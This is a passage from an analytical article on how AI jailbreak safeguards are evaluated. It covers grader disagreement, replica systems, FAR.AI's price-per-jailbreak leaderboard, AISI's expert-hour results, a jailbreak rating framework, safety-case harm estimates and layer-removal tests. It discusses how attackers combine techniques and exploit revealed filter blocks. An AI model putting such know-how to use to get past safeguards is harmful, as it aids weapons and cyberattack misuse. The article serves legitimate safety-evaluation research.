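LlamaGuard also looks much better here than in the pipelines of McKenzie and colleagues, where standard attacks had a success rate of about 80% against two later versions. The studies used different attacks and requests, but the number of tries may explain part of the gap. If a filter misses 9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 40 tries has a 98% chance of getting at least one past it.

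Studies of filters have no common protocol to settle such differences. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters and similar guardrails, reports that teams often design them for particular kinds of attack and publish how many attacks they stop, but not how much computing power they use or how often they refuse harmless requests. It proposes reporting all of these, along with separate figures for attempts that pass the guardrail and attempts that succeed. That would remove the ambiguity in the CodeChameleon result. The proposal doesn't include a measure of account bans or human review.

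### Why outsiders rarely test the real thing

Production safeguards are mostly secret, and companies change them without notice. Chao and colleagues say other researchers can't reproduce many jailbreak results, partly because the tests used commercial services that change. In their own tests, a popular handwritten jailbreak worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, but on none of those to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched it. If so, two researchers who tested the same product before and after the patch could have correctly reported opposite results.

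A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it again years later, although the results won't be exactly the same. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts on their own copy of Vicuna, with settings that should always produce the same answer, 6.3% of the responses changed. Tiny differences in arithmetic, which depended on how the computer grouped the prompts, caused the changes. The researchers could find this out because they controlled the whole system. If a hosted product gives a different answer, an outsider can't tell whether the company changed the model, changed a filter or just grouped the requests differently.

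Testers also risk losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that companies' terms of service and enforcement practices discourage good-faith safety research. They ask major developers to commit to a safe harbour that would protect such research from legal action and account suspensions. Their co-authors include Narayanan, who wrote *AI safety is not a model property* with Kapoor, and two of the researchers who built JailbreakBench.

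The proposal would make it much easier to test filters, but if the company promises not to suspend a tester's account, the tester can't find out how quickly it would have suspended an attacker's. The company could solve this by recording when it would have suspended the account and giving the tester that record afterwards. Bug bounties already let some outsiders attack a real system, but the company chooses the questions and the rules, and often the testers too.

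Even with permission, an outsider usually can't tell which layer blocked a request. If 95 of 100 attacks on a chatbot fail, the model may have refused all 95, or a filter may have blocked 90 of them before they reached the model. The first result would be good news for anyone planning to release the model's weights, but they could learn almost nothing from the second. McKenzie and colleagues advise making all refusals look alike, which makes a system safer but harder to study. The same uncertainty also affects bare-model benchmarks. Nine of the 33 models in HarmBench were closed, and if a developer ran hidden filters in front of one of them, the model's score would include the filters' effect.

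The last reason is that bare models are easier to compare by a single percentage. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine ways of scoring attacks in earlier papers, and changing how much text the model could write moved the success rate by up to 30%. Using the same requests, answer length and grader for every model made it possible to rank them. A whole safeguarded system has many more settings to standardize, including thresholds, attempt limits and rules for closing accounts, and two companies could reasonably choose different ones.

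### Graders disagree about the same answers

The percentage is less reliable than a ranking makes it look. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a grader based on StrongREJECT's scoring rules and compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls to it. In 4.7% of the pairs, the two verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed. They therefore graded every response five times and took the majority verdict.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, presumably because it was a model with safety training. Most of these refusals involved successful attacks. It refused 197 times under the main attack, and a second grader from another developer judged 152 of those responses to be successes. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted every refusal to judge as a failed attack, the measured success rate would have fallen by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

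Different graders disagree with each other far more than one grader disagrees with itself. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 330 responses to jailbreaks by hand and ran eight existing graders on them, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 81%. Accuracy overstates how well the graders did, because the published figures imply that only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so a grader that always answered "failed" would score 78%.

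A more useful question is what success rate each grader would have reported. This depends on its recall, the share of real successes it finds, and its precision, the share of its claimed successes that are real:

$$\text{reported success rate} = \text{true success rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

| Grader | Accuracy | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by Huang and colleagues | (reference) | 22% |
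| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 92% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | about 8% |
| Keyword check and Llama Guard | 78% | 0% |

So the same attacks on the same model could have a success rate of 92% in one paper and 8% in another. The disagreement would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because Huang and colleagues left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. It also arises partly because they required a complete answer to the original question, while any clear attempt counts as a success in HarmBench, so some of HarmBench's "errors" are correct by its own standard.

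Grading errors also go in both directions. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used method of grading with GPT-4 overestimated attack success by an average of 27% compared with manual analysis. In one example, the request was about physical assault and the answer was about attacks on the internet, but other graders counted it as a success. In contrast, when a researcher from the seven-layer study labelled 618 mostly difficult responses without seeing the automated graders' verdicts, the researcher found 494 successes and the graders found only 402.

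Better graders would help, but testing whole systems wouldn't remove the problem and could make it worse. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as harmful. If a bare model gives 740 harmful answers and 260 harmless ones, the grader adds only about 5 false attack successes to the 740 real ones. If a well-guarded system gives 10 harmful answers and 990 harmless ones, the grader adds about 20, which makes the measured attack success rate three times the true one. People therefore have to check a larger share of the apparent failures when the system is stronger.

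### What bare-model tests are good for

Testing the model alone makes it easier to find out why one model resists attacks better than another. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that size made little difference within a model family. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training methods and data matter much more than size. A strong filter would have hidden these differences. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard classifier blocked 96% of the main attack's prompts on both Vicuna and Llama-2, so with the classifier in place, two very different models would have looked almost equally safe against that attack.

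Testing the bare model also lets researchers measure the effects of new training methods. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model against attacks that were updated throughout training. One strong type of attack succeeded on 5.9% of requests to this model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, the usual example of a robust small model. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training. Anyone with the weights can check both findings, but they couldn't be seen from a finished product's refusals.

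A bare-model test is also appropriate for an open-weight model that an attacker runs on their own hardware, as long as the test includes fine-tuning as well as jailbreaks.

These are good reasons to test bare models, but they don't justify using the results to rank products, because the model that does better alone isn't always safer once filters are added.

### Building a replica

Researchers can avoid many of these obstacles by building their own safeguarded system from openly available models and filters. McKenzie and colleagues built one for their attack on a whole pipeline, and Alotaibi and Ahmed built one with seven layers. Researchers know every component of a system they built and can switch any of them off. They can run an adaptive attack for as long as they like without breaking anyone's terms of service, and they can publish the whole system for others to attack.

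A replica is most useful for showing that a kind of weakness exists and how it works. If an attacker can defeat two filters one after the other because the replica reveals which one blocked each attempt, a company whose product reveals the same thing has reason to worry. Researchers can also fix the weakness in the replica and measure whether the fix helps, which they can't do with a commercial product.

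The exact numbers don't carry over so easily. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, three of the five safeguards that could block a prompt had the same block rates on Vicuna and Llama-2, because they read only the prompt. The middle probe, which reads the model's activations, blocked none of the adapted prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama-2. The order of the safeguards also matters, since some change the text that later ones receive.

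Researchers also can't use a replica to measure how strong any particular company's safeguards are. Anthropic trains its classifiers on large collections of examples that outsiders don't have, so a weak public filter is a poor substitute. The company's ordinary software will have its own faults, like the error in Anthropic's first bounty that let text through after a classifier had flagged it. Researchers can invent account histories and pay people to act as reviewers, but because a replica has no real customers, they can't learn how many honest users a product turns away or how long a real attacker's account would last.

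## How can a whole deployed system be tested?

A replica can't show how strong a particular company's safeguards are, so testers have to attack the real product. An attack success rate is a poor summary of what they find. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on each of two chatbots, with ten harmful requests per attack, and get ten harmful answers in 1,000 attempts from each. On system A, ten different attacks worked once each, while on system B, one attack worked on all ten requests. Both have a success rate of 1%, but only B appears to have a universal jailbreak, and anyone who finds it can probably get answers to most of their other harmful requests too.

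### What to measure instead

Testers could record several other things about the same two systems. These numbers are also invented.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expert work to find a universal jailbreak | None found in 200 hours | 3 hours |
| Capability left after a successful attack | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of detecting one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
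| Time to repair a known weakness | 1 day | 30 days |
| Harmless biology questions refused | 8% | 1% |

The hours measure how much effort an attacker needs to get any reliable help. Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries serves a similar purpose. Detection and repair determine how long the help lasts. If people use a jailbreak 100 times a day, B gives 3,000 harmful answers before the repair and A gives 100. The last row shows the downside for A's users, and a biology teacher might reasonably prefer B.

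Testers may soon be unable to distinguish systems by how much capability a model keeps after an attack. Some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers made Claude much worse at science, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

Testers can also express the effort in money, but hours and dollars aren't interchangeable. Three hours of expert work at $200 an hour cost $600, but a beginner with $600 may not know an expert willing to do it. A program that finds jailbreaks automatically removes the need to find one. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a figure in expert hours can become outdated even if the safeguards don't change.

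### A price for breaking each model

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a comparison of this kind in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations against each company's flagship model, plus 500 that an experienced attacker put together. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

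| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

The $58 is the cost of the whole random search on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is a statistical estimate and not a sum that FAR.AI spent. If a fraction *p* of all possible combinations worked, the chance of trying *n* of them without success would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

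$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the combinations work, so an attacker choosing at random would need at least 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a price, which is the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which the search failed. The figure therefore can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

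The price also depends on how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues modelled a careful attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tries each candidate on eight requests, and pays for a full test only of those that look promising. Breaking Gemini's safeguards on hacking would cost this attacker $581, compared with $6,200 for one who fully tests every candidate. Breaking Grok's would cost the careful attacker $206, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average of $24. Hacking is Grok's weakest domain by the $24 figure, but the strongest of the four that broke by the $206 figure. The ranking of the models is much more reliable than these prices, since it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

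Nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. This may be partly because the automated grader missed a third of the biology successes that people had identified. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The effect can't be quite that large, since the same method found ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Missed successes probably don't explain the gap between companies, because people who checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

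### Passing a minimum test

Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in their comparison in advance. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them across so many combinations would have required too many resources. Nasr and colleagues broke defences with this kind of adaptation in their broad tests, so the two clean results show little more than resistance to common attacks. The absence of public jailbreak reports is also weak evidence of safety. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements keep researchers from publishing what they find.

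Even $14,200 isn't a large sum for someone planning mass murder, although that person would also need FAR.AI's software or something like it. The price excludes the cost of any accounts the attacker loses. The tests also used only harmful requests, so the ranking doesn't reflect false refusals.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, but their tests can't confirm it, because they sent prompts to each company's service and graded the responses without learning whether the model or a classifier had blocked a request. By the careful attacker's price, hacking was the most expensive of the domains where attacks succeeded on Gemini. Google has built probes to detect hacking requests, and these may have helped. But hacking was also the most expensive domain on Grok by that measure, so perhaps those requests were simply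 harder to get answered.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to meet this requirement. Timm and colleagues separately recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

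As FAR.AI says, a developer could meet the standard and still have a weak system. The standard is most useful for finding developers that haven't done the basic work of closing weaknesses their competitors already know how to close, and some developers do seem to have skipped this work. According to Timm and colleagues, experts built attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed, and did not find new kinds of weakness.

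A later comparison shows that a company's rank can depend on the threat. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, which it says it funds independently of its private work for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Google had one of the two weakest models in FAR.AI's test, but the results don't conflict because the tracker covered a newer generation and a different kind of attack. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with a few attempts per request could miss.

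### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent longer testing how much work an attack takes. Xander Davies leads its team that attacks companies' safeguards and reports weaknesses to them. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at about 40 times, and only for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

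A 40-fold improvement in half a year is very large. It partly answers the complaint by Rando and colleagues that nobody can tell better defences from outdated attacks, because the attackers here were free to change their methods. But seven hours is still less than one working day, and a funded group could repeat that work for every new model.

More capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers around the model or extra training for robustness. These examples include both system safeguards and model hardening, and a total number of hours can't separate their effects.

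In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.5 also gives six hours for AISI's universal jailbreak on hacking. These results don't show that safeguards have stopped improving since the seven-hour result, because times show a trend only if the domain and access stay the same. Davies found that resistance varies a great deal between domains and companies, and with the kind of access a tester has.

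The hours needed to break a system also depend on who is attacking it. Suppose a specialist needs 7 hours and a beginner would need 700. If AISI's team becomes twice as fast, the measured time falls to 3.5 hours, but the beginner's time doesn't change. Expert hours are therefore a cautious measure of the danger from amateurs, provided the experts don't publish a method that amateurs can copy.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes a more general, five-step way to plan such tests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the steps to a hypothetical company. The company first states which attackers and harms its safeguards have to stop. It then describes the safeguards, collects and documents evidence of how well they work, plans how to keep assessing them after deployment, and assembles everything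 into an argument that they are good enough. Without the first step, the company can't judge whether seven hours is a pass or a fail, because it might be ample protection against a bored teenager but almost useless against a criminal group.

### Rating a single jailbreak

Even a well-defended system will have some jailbreaks, and companies need to decide which to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework is open for comment until December 21 and ranks jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. It therefore does not rate jailbreaks for biological or chemical misuse. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed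 way to judge or compare safeguards in biology.

The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as useful for cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
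| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A beginner can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Their total gives a rating from low to critical.

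A researcher might spend three weeks and a large computing budget finding a prompt that lets a model discover unknown software flaws and write malware as well as it could without safeguards. A beginner could use the prompt by pasting it in and leaving the model to work. This jailbreak would score 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope, 3 for deployment and 0 for discovery, for a total of 9 out of 12. If someone then posted the prompt on a forum, the discovery score would rise to 3 and the total to 12, even though the model had not changed.

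Now suppose the prompt only gets the model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the capability gain is 0. In the framework, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so this jailbreak can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find and use.

Using capability gain this way makes sense for setting priorities, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what criminals can already do is less urgent. But the existing tools used as the baseline include other companies' models. If one company's model readily writes malware, a jailbreak that gets equally good malware from a competitor's model provides no capability gain. One company's weak safeguards can therefore lower the rating of another company's failures. The baseline also rises over time. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so a jailbreak rated 3 today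 might rate 0 next year while doing just as much damage.

Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework in July, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. According to SecurityBrief UK, that draft also adds up four scores, for almost the same qualities. Adding is simple, but it gives a point of discovery the same weight as a point of deployment, and nobody has shown that the two matter equally. Neither framework scores the chance of detecting an attacker, the time needed for a repair, or the number of honest users turned away.

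### From hours to an estimate of harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help. Once the model is capable of it, the developer needs the second kind, which argues that the safeguards are good enough and is much harder to make.

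Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at AISI, give a worked example of the second kind. Their hypothetical developer worries about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, which is about twice FAR.AI's lower limit for the strongest models. Experts on the threat list the requests that a novice would need to make. Paid attackers then try to get answers from the safeguarded system, and the developer records how many requests each attacker has fulfilled after each hour. The developer grades each answer's helpfulness against that of an answer from the unguarded model, so the measure accounts for any lost capability.

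The developer tests account bans separately, because repeatedly closing testers' accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The system only notifies testers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes 8 hours and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 24 hours to the tester's time.

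The next step is to estimate how many people would give up. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts to cause the harm each year, *D* the damage from one success, *f(t)* the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage each year is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the AI system and for a world with the safeguarded system, and the difference is the risk that the system adds. Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. If someone makes *Q* requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E(r)* days, then

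$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

A person using the safeguarded system makes the same progress as one using the unguarded model, but takes longer. Suppose a novice makes five requests a day, and each day's requests require two extra days of work on jailbreaks. The 150 requests that would take 30 days with the unguarded model now take 90. The novice is therefore as likely to succeed after 90 days with safeguards as after 30 days without them.

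Here is the whole calculation with invented numbers:

| Time a person will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 15% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 270 days | 5% | 2% | 10% | 4% |

With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each success, the expected number of deaths a year is 17.5 with no AI, 190 with the unguarded model and 35 with the safeguarded system. So releasing the model without safeguards adds 172.5 expected deaths a year, while releasing it with them adds 17.5. If the company had set its limit at 20, it could release the system. (A limit of 20 deaths a year would be hard to defend in public, but the calculation works the same way for any limit.)

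The estimate also has to hold after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. The developer in the example therefore keeps its own attackers working, pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and commits to restoring safety within a month of a warning. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. Risk took three months to pass the limit, because harmful projects need time to benefit from the model's help. The simulation used illustrative inputs, so the three months don't describe any real product.

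### The weakest inputs

The evasion times come from an experiment, but most of the other inputs are expert judgements. Nobody has good data on how many people will try to build a biological weapon next year or how long they will persist, because such attempts are rare and people hide them. Suppose, in the invented example, that 10% of people are willing to spend 270 days, instead of 5%, and that 75% will spend 30 days. The system then adds 27.5 expected deaths a year and fails the test. A change of five percentage points in a guess about how long people will persist has reversed the decision, and jailbreak testing could not show which guess is right.

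Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious parameter values to compensate. For instance, the model assumes that attempts are independent, which may not hold if people share a jailbreak. It also assumes that an AI system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it ignores help that changes which projects people think of trying.

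The list of requests is another weak point, because experts might leave off a route that a novice could use to reach the same goal. A system might then resist every test request and still provide the help. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing test tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, so that success on them would come sooner than success on the real harmful tasks.

The method fits slow projects best, because someone who builds a weapon over many months gives the company time to notice and repair a jailbreak. An attacker who needs only a few answers to damage a computer network may finish before anyone reacts, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. Unfortunately, the Frontier Model Forum's framework and AISI's six-hour result both concern hacking.

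False refusals have no place in the calculation at all, so someone has to weigh the estimated harm against lost usefulness separately.

Still, if a developer writes down its guesses about how many people will try to get past its safeguards and how soon they will give up, others can dispute them. A company that says only that its safeguards are "robust" is also making such guesses, without disclosing them.

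### Do the results outlast the product?

A researcher who prefers to study models could object that these results describe only one product in one month. FAR.AI's results support this objection. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built biological jailbreaks fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other domains stayed similar or rose. A product may no longer exist by the time a careful study of it appears, and the study may not explain why that version failed.

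Layer-removal tests are the best way to address this problem. Testers attack the complete system, then switch off one safeguard and attack it again. The attack success rates will go out of date, but the difference between them may show something about the safeguard that also holds in other systems. Sharma and colleagues made this kind of comparison by rerunning attackers' prompts with Anthropic's classifiers switched off.

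A proper test needs more than one removal, because the effect of a safeguard depends on what else is present. Suppose testers measure attack success on four versions of a system:

| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 80% | 40% |
| With classifier | 10% | 8% |

Hardening the model lowers attack success by 40 percentage points when there is no classifier, but by only two when there is one. It would therefore look very effective in a test of the bare model and nearly useless in a test that removed it from the full system, though both results would be accurate. Hardening alone halves attack success and the classifier alone cuts it to an eighth, so together they would cut it to a sixteenth of its original level, or 5%, if their effects were independent. The table shows 8%, which suggests that the two safeguards tend to stop the same attacks.

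If the same overlap appeared in several companies' products, it would be a finding about hardened models and classifiers in general, and it would still be useful after those products were discontinued. A single company's table can't establish that. The overlap may also not hold when attackers change their methods.

Attackers need to develop new attacks for each version of the system, because reusing prompts written to get past a safeguard can understate how much that safeguard contributed. With seven safeguards, removing one at a time requires testing eight versions, including the full system, and testing every combination requires 2⁷, or 128. At 200 expert hours per version, the eight versions would take 1,600 hours and all 128 would take 25,600. Most teams would have to test a few important pairs of safeguards and use automated attacks for the rest.

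*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) proposes a way to find the weak layer that takes less work. It sorts safeguards into four checkpoints, by whether they act on the input or the output and whether they look for literal wording or intent. Each of its 13 test techniques targets one checkpoint. If the techniques aimed at output checks succeed far more often than the others, the developer knows to examine those checks first. Outsiders could use this approach without switching anything off, but its conclusions depend on each technique testing only the checkpoint it targets.

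Only the developer of a commercial product can switch its layers off, or give a tester such as AISI the means to do it. The developer wouldn't have to publish the jailbreaks or the details of its classifiers. A table like the one above, with the hours spent on each version and the rate of false refusals, would be enough for other researchers to compare with their own results.
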